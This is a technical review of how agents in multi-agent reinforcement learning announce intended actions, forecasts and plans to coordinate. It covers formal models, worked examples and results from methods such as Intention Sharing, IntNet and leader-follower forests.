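# Announcing Intended Actions Before Acting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and Whether It Carries Over to AI Assistants

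## Why agents tell each other what they are about to do

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial, error and reward to act in a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, cars in a traffic simulator or players in a computer game. In many of these systems, the agents can also send each other messages. Some messages announce what an agent intends to do before it acts, so that the others can adjust their own actions. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with a car's turn signal. The signal shows other drivers what the driver is about to do, not what the driver can see, so they can slow down in time.

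In all such systems, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward at each time step. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed and heard to an action, and it learns by changing this policy to increase the total reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers the cooperative case, where the whole team gets one joint reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Each agent sees only part of the world, as when a warehouse robot in one aisle cannot see past the shelf into the next.

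The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes it hard for one central controller to make every decision. The most common methods therefore train the agents together but let them act separately. During training, the algorithm can use any available information, including every agent's policy and the true state of the simulated world. After training, each agent has only its own observations and any messages it receives. Because the agents choose their actions separately and at the same time, two actions that are each reasonable can work badly together, a failure called miscoordination.

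### The formal model

Researchers usually write the cooperative problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ with these parts:

- I is the set of n agents.
- S is the set of states the world can be in, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) takes one from each agent.
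- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a moves the world from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive.
- O(a, s′, o) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o after action a has led to s′.
- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after its own history hᵢ of observations and actions. The joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

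π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. This problem is NEXP-complete, so in the worst case solving it takes what Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential effort. More important here, the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, so once the histories are fixed, each agent draws its action independently of the others.

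*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first published in 2004) adds a message channel to the Dec-POMDP tuple, consisting of a set Σ of possible messages and a cost for sending each one, including a null message with zero cost. Each agent then needs one policy for choosing messages and another for choosing actions, and the action policy can depend on the messages the agent has received. Amato points out that an ordinary Dec-POMDP can already represent all this by including messages among the actions and observations and subtracting their costs from the reward. Keeping the channel separate makes it easier to ask about the value of a message.

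### Two robots at a crossing

A small example puts a number on it. Two robots reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. The team's score is:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −1 (collision) | 1 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the robots cannot communicate and each goes with probability p. Exactly one of them goes with probability 2p(1 − p), and they collide with probability p². The expected score is therefore

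2p(1 − p) − p² = 2p − 3p²

which peaks at p = 1/3 with a score of 1/3. Even then, both robots wait four times in nine, and once in nine they crash. Now let robot 1 choose first and announce its choice. Robot 2 does the opposite, and the score is 1 if robot 1 announces "go". (If it announces "wait", robot 2 goes, and the score is again 1.) The announcement is worth 2/3 of a point per meeting.

The figure of 1/3 depends on the two robots using the same p. With different probabilities p and q, the expected score is p + q − 3pq, so if one robot always goes and the other always waits, they score 1 without communicating. A rule of the road therefore works as well as a message, if the robots have one and can tell which of them it favours. Often they can't, because many training methods give every agent a copy of the same network, and two copies facing each other across a symmetrical crossing receive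 matching inputs and produce matching probabilities. Some designers give each copy an identity number as an extra input, so that training can settle on "number 1 goes" and the robots don't need messages at this crossing.

Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) measured nearly the same situation in *Decentralized Master-Mind*. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and must swap places, so at one point exactly one of them has to give way. They trained three existing kinds of pathfinding policy on this corridor alone and drew 1,000 joint actions from each trained copy. All three let the agents communicate before acting, yet only about half the joint actions were valid, and the rest were split roughly equally between stalls and collisions. Two agents that each flipped a fair coin to decide whether to give way would produce the same split, which would score 1/4 at the crossing.

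Their own method has the agents exchange tentative actions over several rounds, starting from random ones, and commit only at the end. Valid joint actions rose to 94.8% with four rounds, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. For comparison, suppose two agents each toss a coin every round and settle as soon as the results differ. They are still tied after K rounds with probability (1/2)ᴷ, so 93.75% of pairs are valid after four rounds and 99.6% after eight. The trained agents do about as well. Their advantage over the older policies in this corridor is that they can see each other's tentative actions before committing.

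### What a message can carry, and when it arrives

An agent at the crossing could describe what it sees ("the crossing is clear, and there is a pallet behind me") or announce its present action ("I am going now"). It could also announce a plan, meaning the actions it expects to take over the next several steps ("I'll wait, then go, then turn left"), though the plan may still change.

Most of the literature is about messages that describe what the sender already knows. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, divide message content into existing knowledge, such as past observations and actions, and "imagined future knowledge", which includes intended actions, action probabilities and plans. They list 28 methods under existing knowledge and four under future knowledge. Later systems often combine the two. Parada, Yu and Angeloudis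 (2026), in *IntNet*, argue that sharing observations is not enough when safety is at stake. Their simulated cars send messages twice per step. Each car first sends an encoding of what it senses and its latest action probabilities, then a forecast of those probabilities for the next two steps. They report fewer collisions than other communicating methods on a highway, at an intersection and in lane merging. The cars also learn whom to send messages to and how to weigh the ones they receive, so comparing whole systems cannot by itself show that the forecasts reduced collisions.

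Which kind of message is useful depends on when it arrives. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; originally from 2002) models every time step as two phases. Agents first observe and send messages, then read the messages from the others before acting. A message such as "I am going now" therefore arrives in time for the other agents to use it.

In many learned systems, messages arrive with a delay. Amato notes that in two influential early methods, an agent choosing its action at time t reads the messages from time t − 1, and Kim and colleagues build the same lag into their system. At the crossing, robot 2 would read "I am going now" one step late, after the robots had already collided. A message sent at t − 1 can help the robots coordinate their actions at time t only if it forecasts what the sender will do, as in "I will go at the next step". A late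 description can still be useful for other purposes, since a pallet that blocked the aisle a moment ago is probably still there.

Kim and colleagues compared silent agents with agents that sent their own current observation and action, which the others read one step later. In three simulated tasks (catching prey, reaching assigned landmarks and crossing a traffic junction), the two did about equally well over ten runs of each. Agents that sent an encoded imagined trajectory, a simulated run of their own future, did better than both. The contrast was sharpest when four predators had to split into pairs. Agents that sent imagined trajectories did split up, while three established methods whose learned messages drew on past and present information did no better than silence.

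The delay that the team blames can't fully explain why the plain observation-and-action messages failed. In the junction task, the observation included the sender's assigned route, which the other cars could not see and which stays valid until the car arrives. A one-step delay hardly makes that information less useful, yet the messages didn't improve performance. Perhaps the receiving networks could not make good use of raw observations, in which case some of the advantage of forecasts comes from how the sender presents the information.

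### Why sharing observations is enough in theory

Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages carry no penalty, a team that shares every observation at every step, and then follows the best joint policy for that shared information, does at least as well as a team using any other messages. This seems to make announcing intended actions unnecessary.

The proof shows that a team whose agents share all their observations can imitate any other way of communicating, including one in which agents keep quiet or lie. If the team earns an expected reward of K under the other scheme, it can also earn K under full sharing, because each agent can work out which messages its teammates would have sent and act exactly as it would have on receiving them. Full sharing therefore never does worse, and it may allow a better action policy that the other scheme's messages could not support.

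Communication without a penalty also makes the problem easier. When all agents have the same information, the team is equivalent to one agent that sees all the observations and chooses all the actions. The worst-case complexity then falls from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as planning for a single agent with a partial view. Goldman and Zilberstein reach a related conclusion for messages that reduce the team's reward. If every message carries the same penalty and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, no language does better than one in which agents send their observations.

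This depends on several assumptions. Messages arrive instantly and without error, and agents forget nothing. The model of the task is common knowledge, meaning that every agent has it, knows that the others have it, and so on. Most importantly, the agents follow an action policy optimised for the team as a whole.

The theorem's result at the crossing depends on that last assumption. Both robots already see everything relevant, so sharing observations changes nothing. The theorem still holds because the best joint policy, in which robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, scores 1. At least one optimal joint policy is always deterministic, and when both robots hold the same one, robot 2 can compute robot 1's action from what they both see, so an announcement would add no information.

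### Why announcements still help learning agents

The crossing has a second optimal policy, in which robot 2 goes and robot 1 waits. If each robot follows the policy in which it goes, they collide, even though each is doing its part of an optimal policy. Sharing more observations does not help, because the robots already agree about the state of the world.

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; written in 1996) describes the problem of choosing among equally good joint actions. In its example, two agents score 1 if both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise, so choosing at random earns half the best score on average. Boutilier lists three kinds of remedy: communication, which can be as simple as agents telling each other what they will do; convention, such as driving on the right; and learning from repeated play.

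Agents that learn to coordinate by watching each other can take several rounds to agree on a choice that an announcement would settle in the first. Each of Boutilier's agents counts what the other has done and responds to the more frequent choice. Suppose that on the first try A goes left and B goes right. A now expects B to go right again and B expects A to go left again, so both switch and fail to match a second time. The counts are then level, so they choose at random and have another even chance of matching. The probability that they are still uncoordinated halves every two rounds, which is quick in this small game. But when actions sometimes fail and the agents see only where everyone ended up, they can keep failing to match until an action happens to fail. Boutilier found that the more reliable the actions were, the longer the agents took to coordinate.

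Training agents together does not always settle such ties. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, accept the free-communication result and have their agents share what they observe. They still add announcements, because agents trained together act independently and may break ties differently. Their agents decide in order, and each learns the actual actions of those before it; choosing that order is a separate problem. Ties are harder to settle for agents that have never trained together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) addresses policies that are each optimal but incompatible with one another. It proposes a tie-breaking function, which ranks such policies so that separate designers consistently pick the same one. The function works like Boutilier's convention, except that the people training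 the agents follow it rather than the agents.

Even if agents agree on a policy, it changes as they learn. Zhu and colleagues call this problem non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment shifts as its teammates' policies adapt. A robot that has learned to expect its partner to wait may be relying on a policy the partner has since dropped. An announcement, by contrast, comes from the policy the sender is using at that moment.

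Agents also announce their actions because many training methods require policies that choose at random, and an agent's observations don't include the outcome of another agent's random draw. Vyaltsev and colleagues use this to explain what happens in their corridor. Agents with the older policies share information there, but each then draws its final action independently. Better information can change each agent's probabilities, but it cannot make one agent's draw depend on the other's. An agent that announces its action has already drawn it, so the receiver can take it into account when choosing its own.

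Announcing an intended action can also take less data than sharing everything an agent observes. Amato remarks that sharing all information is usually intractable, and Goldman and Zilberstein's result no longer holds when some messages take fewer resources to send than others, since a shorter message may then save resources and be just as useful. The cars in Parada and colleagues' work scan their surroundings with 64 rays at every step and then pick one of five actions, which takes only three bits to announce.

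## Choosing what to announce and computing it

An agent can announce its next action, its destination or every step of its route. If it has not settled on one route, it can describe where it is likely to be. It can also send the probability that its policy assigns to each action. These announcements differ in how much information the agent has to send and how soon they become outdated.

### Five kinds of content

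The next action is the smallest thing to send, but it covers a single time step, so the agent needs a new message for every move. Vyaltsev and colleagues spend several messages on each move, because their agents revise the announced action before taking it. Each agent keeps five scores, one each for waiting and for moving up, down, left or right, and starts them at random values. In every round it sends its scores to as many as twelve neighbours, along with a learned summary of its situation. After reading the neighbours' messages, it draws one action at random from its updated probabilities, as a kind of vote, and moves its scores towards that vote:

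new scores = (1 − δ) × old scores + δ × vote

The step size δ lies between 0 and 1, so earlier votes still count. After the last round, the agent takes the action with the highest score. Agents using this method solved 1,598 of 1,600 benchmark tasks, though with help from a collision filter that has access to every agent's position.

An announced destination stays accurate for longer than an announced action. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a planning agent that uses a template sentence to tell its partners its current sub-goal, but only when that sub-goal changes. The partners then avoid choosing the same one. This takes little communication and prevents duplicated work, but it does little to keep two robots with different destinations from meeting in the same corridor, since neither has announced a route.

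A full trajectory gives both the route and its timing. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated cars on a six-lane highway that broadcast their planned trajectories. Each car sent a new trajectory when its plan had changed significantly or more than a second had passed since the last one. If another car was in the way of a lane change, the car changing lanes asked it to slow down briefly. When the asking car assumed that nearby vehicles would keep their present speed, 57% of these manoeuvres succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When it used their shared trajectories instead, 85% and 79% succeeded.

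These gains are close to an upper limit, because the "shared" trajectories came from the same movement model that drove the simulated traffic, while the alternative was a crude guess. Even so, between 15% and 21% of the manoeuvres failed, mostly because something happened more than 500 metres ahead, outside the range of the forecast, and the effects travelled back down the road. A car's plan can therefore go out of date because of a vehicle whose messages it has never received. Standards bodies have so far made sharing planned trajectories optional. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineering, allows them in its messages for coordinating manoeuvres. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, recently decided to allow them about once a second in the messages cars use to report their position and speed.

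An agent considering several routes can instead send a probability distribution over places. In *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (Yang, Cao and Sartoretti, 2023), each robot describes its likely future positions as a two-dimensional bell curve, which takes five numbers however many routes the robot considers. The curve is less specific than a trajectory, but it stays roughly correct if the robot switches to another route through the same area.

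An agent can also send a summary of its policy. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020), the agents are traffic lights and cars in a platoon. Each message includes a "policy fingerprint", the probabilities the sender gave to its possible actions at the previous step. The fingerprint shows neighbours how the sender currently behaves, which matters when every agent's policy keeps changing during training. The probabilities come from the previous step because the agents communicate before they compute the current ones.

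A fingerprint leaves out the result of the sender's random draw, and at a tie the draw is what the receiver needs. Vyaltsev and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity called total correlation:

TC(A | X) = E[ D( P(A | X) ‖ P(A₁ | X) × … × P(Aₙ | X) ) ]

Here A is the joint action an expert would choose, X is everything the agents know when they act, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is zero if the agents' good choices are independent once X is known. In the narrow corridor, where the expert picks "you go, I wait" or "I go, you wait" with equal probability, the result is log 2, or one bit. Two agents still lack that bit after telling each other "I will go with probability one half", but either can supply it by announcing "I am going".

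| Content | What the agent sends | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | One choice from a list | The next time step |
| Destination | One place or sub-goal | A new goal |
| Full trajectory | A position for every step covered | Any change of speed or route |
| Distribution over paths | Five numbers in two dimensions | A move to a different area |
| Policy fingerprint | One probability per action | A new observation or a training update |

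### How Intention Sharing computes a message

In 2021, Kim and colleagues introduced Intention Sharing, a method that uses imagined trajectories as messages. Each agent simulates its own near future and learns what to send from it, so the designer does not choose which part of the plan to announce.

At time t, an agent has its observation o(t) and the messages m(t−1) that all agents sent one step earlier. It uses these to pick its real action a(t). It then builds its trajectory as follows:

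1. It predicts what the other agents are doing, b̂(t) = f(o(t)), where f is a neural network that learns to model the teammates.
2. It predicts its own next observation, ô(t+1) = o(t) + g(o(t), a(t), b̂(t)). The second network, g, predicts only the change in the observation, which reduces errors early in training.
3. It puts the predicted observation through its own policy π to get its next imagined action, â(t+1) = π(ô(t+1), m(t−1)).
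4. It feeds the imagined observation and action back into the first step, and repeats until the trajectory has H entries.

The result is

τ = (τ(t), τ̂(t+1), …, τ̂(t+H−1)), where τ̂(t+k) = (ô(t+k), â(t+k))

The first entry is real, so H = 5 means the present step and four imagined ones. The simulation uses the same old messages m(t−1) throughout, although teammates would actually send new ones at every step. Kim and colleagues also tried predicting the future messages, but this made the errors worse.

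The agent then compresses the trajectory with attention, a standard technique for taking a weighted average whose weights depend on the context. Write τ₁, …, τ_H for the entries of the trajectory. With three learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, the agent computes a query q = W_Q m(t−1) from the messages it has received, and for each entry a key k_h = W_K τ_h and a value v_h = W_V τ_h. The weights and the message are

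α_h = exp(q·k_h / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

m(t) = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_H v_H

where d is the length of the query. Because the query comes from the others' messages, what an agent stresses about its own future depends on what its teammates have just announced. The message is five numbers long in one of the test tasks and three in the other two, whatever the value of H. A longer forecast therefore costs the sender more computation but takes no extra bandwidth.

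### How the receivers train the message

The two prediction networks learn by comparing their outputs with what the other agents did and what the agent itself saw next, while the attention matrices learn from the message's effect on the agents that receive it.

Kim and colleagues built their method on MADDPG, an existing algorithm in which every agent has a critic during training. The critic Q estimates the agent's long-run reward from the observations and actions of the whole team. The matrices of agent i, written Wᵢ, change in the direction

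∇J(Wᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ E[ ∂mᵢ/∂Wᵢ × ∂aⱼ/∂mᵢ × ∂Qⱼ/∂aⱼ ]

From right to left, the factors measure how much agent j's estimated reward would change if that agent acted slightly differently (∂Qⱼ/∂aⱼ), how much its action would change if the message from agent i were slightly different (∂aⱼ/∂mᵢ), and how the message depends on the sender's matrices (∂mᵢ/∂Wᵢ). The sum runs over all N agents, including the sender, because its policy also reads its own last message.

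This formula does not reward the sender for describing its plan accurately. The prediction networks are trained to make the forecast accurate, but the matrices then turn it into whatever numbers make the receivers act better. Those numbers have no fixed meaning outside the team, so an agent from a different training run would not have learned to interpret them.

### What the Intention Sharing experiments found

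Kim and colleagues modified three standard tasks to require more coordination. In predator-prey, two, three or four predators hunt nine stationary prey. Teams of two or three start from the same spot and have to spread out, while in the team of four, two predators are needed at once to catch any prey. In cooperative navigation, three agents must each reach an assigned landmark, and the researchers enlarged the agents to make collisions more likely. At the traffic junction, three or four cars choose how far to advance along their routes, earning 20 points for a safe arrival and losing 10 for a collision.

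The baselines were silent MADDPG agents, agents that sent their plain observation and action, and three methods with learned messages. These were DIAL, which trains messages through the receivers' gradients; TarMAC, which directs messages to particular agents; and ATOC, which learns when to communicate. All ran on the same underlying algorithm, with ten random seeds each. The three learned methods outperformed the silent agents except with four predators, and Intention Sharing outperformed every baseline in all the tasks.

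One recorded episode with three predators shows how the messages work. At the start, no agent has received a message, and predators 1 and 3 both imagine going left. One step later, after reading the first messages, predator 1 keeps its plan, but predator 3 now plans to hunt near the centre, and this change separates the two. Predator 3's first announcement is therefore wrong as soon as the others can read it. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this mismatch "message deceiving".

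Further experiments set H to 3, 5 or 7 on the four-predator task and the three-car junction. Training was slower at 7, but all three settings ended above the silent baseline. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average hurt performance more. At the junction, agents with averaged forecasts still did better than silent agents. With four predators, averaged forecasts sped up training, but the agents finished at about the same level as silent ones. So on the task where forecasts seemed to matter most, they did little for final performance without learned attention weights.

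The remaining experiment tested whether agents gain from sharing a forecast or simply from having one. Its agents fed their imagined trajectory into their own policy and sent no messages. They did worse than agents using Intention Sharing in the two- and three-predator tasks. Kim and colleagues did not run this control on the four-predator task, where the claim for sharing intentions is strongest. The results rule out foresight alone as the explanation, but the control agents also lost all communication. A stricter control would keep the forecast private and let the agents exchange learned messages about the present.

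They also averaged the attention weights with three predators, once with every agent seeing everything and once with each seeing only the agents near it:

| | Present | +1 step | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full observation** | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| **Partial observation** | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents with a full view mainly send the present and the farthest step, and that agents with a partial view favour the present and the next step because sharing observations matters more to them. The weights support this only loosely. Equal weights would be 0.20 each, so the farthest step gets no more than an equal share even under full observation, and the weight on the present is almost the same in both rows. With a partial view, weight mainly moves from the farthest step to nearer ones, which would also happen if agents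 that see less make worse long forecasts. Messages also arrive one step late, so the "present" entry is one step old when another agent reads it. Averages also hide what agents do at important moments. For example, agents near a prey put the highest weight on the step at which they expected to reach it.

### What followed Intention Sharing

The survey *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses Intention Sharing alongside an earlier method called MACI, and notes that Intention Sharing adds a model of the other agents to the model of the environment. Intention Sharing's imagined-trajectory module has since appeared in other work, including *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), which compares planned messages with freely learned ones.

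However, agents still do not usually send each other forecasts. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, cite work on shared intentions but have their agents send encoded observations. During training only, an extra network predicts an agent's next observation from its earlier observations and messages, which pushes the agents to send information that will still matter one step later. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the agents have a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from their actions, and they train on imagined steps inside it. Yet they send each other only their action and state estimate from the previous step, so an agent cannot take into account what its teammates are about to do.

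### Sharing a distribution over paths

Yang and colleagues study a problem in which several robots explore an area to map something such as pollution, each with a limited path length. The robots pool their measurements, and every new measurement can make a different area look more interesting, so a robot that announces one exact route will often abandon it.

Each robot therefore samples eight possible routes from its own policy, treating the other robots as stationary. It fits a bell curve to points on these routes and broadcasts the curve. One version uses only the last point of each route, so the curve describes where the robot may end up, and the other uses every waypoint. Each robot adds up the curves it receives from its teammates to get a single map of where they are likely to go. It uses this map and its own estimate of the pollution to choose its next waypoint.

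The score is the uncertainty left in the high-interest areas when the robots have used up their path length, so lower is better. With three robots and a path length of 3 each, on a map one unit wide, a learned planner without the shared curves scored 13.39. The shared curves gave these results:

| Waypoints per sampled route | Destinations only | All waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.55 | 9.65 |
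| 6 | 12.53 | 8.43 |
| 9 | 12.61 | 8.92 |

Destinations worked best with short routes. Curves through all waypoints worked best at medium length, although the longer routes were less stable from one decision to the next. Yang and colleagues think the robots' attention-based network learned which parts of the map to trust. The all-waypoint version may also do better because it always includes the next few stops, which the robot is most likely to visit, while the destination version keeps only the least certain point of each route. The differences between 6 and 9 waypoints are small compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.91). The advantage of all waypoints over destinations alone is much clearer.

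Treating announced paths as certain gave far worse results. In one baseline without learning, each robot planned by random search around the exact paths the others had announced. Its score worsened from 16.90 with short paths to 55.95 with medium ones and 151.59 with long ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to robots planning around paths that their teammates later dropped. Some of it probably comes from the search method, since good long paths are harder to find at random.

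The curves also helped when the robots could communicate only over short distances. At a range of 0.3, the planner without curves scored 25.35 (lower is better), the destination version 24.34, and the version with all waypoints 16.04. The all-waypoints version also let each robot take the first step of its best sampled route. With unlimited range, this extra search improved the score only from 8.25 to 7.76, so most of the gain seems to come from the shared curves.

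### Sending predicted fingerprints between cars

Parada and colleagues take the fingerprint from Chu and colleagues' work and extend it into the future. Once the cars in IntNet have shared what they sense and their latest fingerprints, each one predicts its next observation and works out which action probabilities its policy would give there:

ô(t+1) = f(o(t), F(t−1))

ô(t+h) = f(ô(t+h−1), F(t+h−1)) for h > 1

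fp(t+h) = π(· | ô(t+h), messages)

F stands for the fingerprints of the other cars, and fp for the car's own. The announcement is the list fp(t+1), …, fp(t+H). Intention Sharing predicts the teammates' actions with a separate network, whereas these cars use the probabilities their teammates have sent. They also send all H fingerprints without compressing them into a fixed-length message. With five actions and H = 2, that makes ten probabilities. Neither message includes the fingerprint for the present step. A car sends what it senses now, its fingerprint from t−1 and its predicted fingerprints from t+1 onwards.

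The team trained every method with three random seeds and tested it over 100 episodes per scenario. The arrival rate is the share of episodes in which all the connected cars reached their destinations. MAGIC, a method that learns which agents should exchange messages, was the best of the three communicating baselines.

| | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No communication** | 62.6% | 65.3% | 10.3% |
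| **MAGIC** | 77.6% | 75.4% | 66.1% |
| **IntNet** | 97.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |

The gap is widest in lane merging, where one car's move depends most on what the others do next. At the intersection, the team also raised the number of cars from two to ten. Neither IntNet nor the baseline IC3Net had collisions with two cars, but with ten, IntNet had at least one collision in 5.2% of episodes and IC3Net in 15.4%. A learned scheduler cut the number of communication links to 41% of those available, and the success rate was 88.2% with it and 86.3% without.

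Parada and colleagues chose H = 2 after trying every value from 1 to 6 in the lane-merging scenario, where success fell and became more variable beyond two steps. They did not test H = 0, which would have removed the forecast and kept the rest of the system, so the results show how far ahead to predict but not how much predicting helps. They also chose H by test success in the scenario where IntNet later had its largest lead, which may inflate that lead a little but can hardly account for its 27 percentage points over MAGIC.

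### How far ahead to forecast

A forecast must extend far enough ahead that the receiver still has time to respond after the message arrives. Forecasting further than that gives the receiver more information, but each step is predicted from the one before it, so errors carry forward.

Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most ε, and that one step of the real environment multiplies a small difference between two states by at most L. After n predictions the error is at most

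ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L above 1, this grows roughly in proportion to εLᴴ/(L − 1), as given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In Intention Sharing the first entry is real, so H = 3, 5 and 7 mean two, four and six predictions. If L is 1.5, the largest possible errors are 2.5ε, 8.1ε and 20.8ε. If L is exactly 1, the error grows linearly, to 2ε, 4ε and 6ε. If L is 0.5, it never reaches 2ε, because the environment damps small differences. L may be small for cars on an open road, but it can be very large near a collision, where a few centimetres determine what happens next.

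Predicting other agents adds further error. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) derives a limit on how far results in a simulated world can differ from real ones. One term in that limit is (k + 1) times the summed errors in predicting each of the other agents, where k is the number of simulated steps, so it grows with both the number of agents and the number of steps. The method therefore simulates badly predicted agents for fewer steps and uses actions from their real policies for the rest, which requires those agents to supply them.

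Measured errors do not always grow as fast as the worst case. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models over increasing horizons. One started out accurate, but its error grew exponentially. The other three had much flatter error curves, possibly because they gradually lost the details of the starting situation and relied on general patterns of motion instead. A curve that is flat for this reason has a drawback for announcements, because a forecast without the details of the sender's situation gives a teammate little information about that sender.

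Researchers have also found ways to make long simulations more reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models instead of the five in earlier work, and normalises the values inside each network. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined sequences produced better robot policies throughout the tested range, perhaps because more of them lasted long enough to reach a success the robot could learn from. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no existing remedy eliminates the build-up of errors. It recommends, among other approaches, returning regularly to what the agent has observed. Agents that announce plans can do this at every step by starting each forecast from the latest observation, so errors accumulate within a message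 but do not carry over to the next.

The best horizons in the multi-agent experiments were short. In Intention Sharing, three or five entries trained faster than seven. Medium-length routes gave the best all-waypoint curves for the mapping robots, and two steps worked best for the merging cars. Better world models might lengthen these horizons, but only up to a point, because an announced plan can fail either when the sender mispredicts the world or when it changes its plan after hearing from the others. Predator 3 turned towards the centre because of what it heard from the others, so a perfect model of the prey and the terrain would not have made its first announcement more accurate.

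## Settling who announces first and who adapts

Suppose both robots at the crossing announce "wait" at the same moment. Each hears that the other will give way, so both switch to "go" and collide. Each announcement matched its sender's intention when it was sent, but no longer did once the sender adapted to the other robot's announcement.

*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, by Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), uses the same example and puts it into symbols. Agent i forms an intention ũᵢ from its observation oᵢ and announces it. After hearing the other agent's intention, it chooses its real action uᵢ:

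ũ₁ = π(o₁), ũ₂ = π(o₂)

u₁ = π(o₁, ũ₂), u₂ = π(o₂, ũ₁)

Agent 2 responds to agent 1's announced action, ũ₁, but agent 1 then takes action u₁. The announcement is stale if u₁ differs from ũ₁, and staleness does harm if Q(u₁, u₂) < Q(ũ₁, ũ₂), where Q is the expected long-run reward. At the crossing, if both robots announce "wait" and then both go, the score falls from 0 to −1. Staleness can also help, as when both announce "go" and then wait, which raises the score from −1 to 0.

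Averaged over all cases, this kind of exchange gains the robots nothing. Let each announce "go" with probability p and then do the opposite of what it hears. If the announcements differ, both stand and the pair scores 1. Two announcements of "wait" end in a crash. The expected score is

2p(1 − p) − (1 − p)²

which is the formula for silent robots with p and 1 − p swapped. Its peak is still 1/3, now at p = 2/3. Robots that kept the p = 1/3 that suited them when silent would do worse than before and score 0.

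### Letting announcements flow one way

The two robots avoid the problem if only one of them adapts. Robot 1 chooses its action, announces it and keeps to it, so u₁ = π(o₁). Robot 2 then responds to the action Robot 1 will actually take, so u₂ = π(o₂, u₁).

Liu and colleagues tested pairs of agents in one-step games where both agents receive the same reward. In some pairs neither agent shared its intended action, in some both did, and in some only one did. The agents acted at random throughout training, so they tried every joint action many times, which rules out too little exploration as the cause of any failure. The pairs in which only one agent shared reliably found the best joint action, while the other pairs fluctuated and missed it.

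With more than two agents, the team must also settle who leads whom. Liu and colleagues let the agents learn this from how much they depend on each other. Agent i computes attention weights wᵢⱼ, one for each other agent j, which add up to 1. An agent's rank depends on how much weight the others give it:

ρᵢ = (sum of all wⱼᵢ) − (sum of all wᵢⱼ) = (sum of all wⱼᵢ) − 1

The agent with the highest ρ becomes the root of a tree. The algorithm then finds the unplaced agent that depends most on any placed agent, and attaches it as that agent's follower. If the unplaced agent depends even more on another unplaced agent, the algorithm instead starts a new tree with the highest-ranked remaining agent. The result is a leader-follower forest, in which every agent receives the final actions of all agents above it in its tree.

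In an example with three robots, robot 1 gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the others, robot 2 gives 0.9 to robot 1 and 0.1 to robot 3, and robot 3 gives 0.7 to robot 1 and 0.3 to robot 2. The ranks are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4, so robot 1 is the root and both others attach to it. No announcement in this tree can become outdated, but robots 2 and 3 can still miscoordinate because they decide at the same time without hearing each other's actions.

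There are no correct attention weights to train on, so a second learning process adjusts the weights by trial and error. Its reward combines an estimate of how well the team will do under a given forest with a measure of how much the messages raised each agent's confidence. Confidence here means the gap between the agent's best and second-best actions.

The main test was a hunt on a 10 × 10 grid with eight predators and eight prey. Two adjacent predators had to attempt a catch at the same moment to earn 10 points, and a predator that tried alone incurred a penalty for the team. A stale announcement could therefore lose the team points by leading a predator to expect help that did not come. CommNet, which averages everyone's messages, failed once the penalty reached 1.25, and Intention Sharing also failed to solve the task. The forest learned reliably at every penalty. It also did best on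 four maps of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one unit in a battle.

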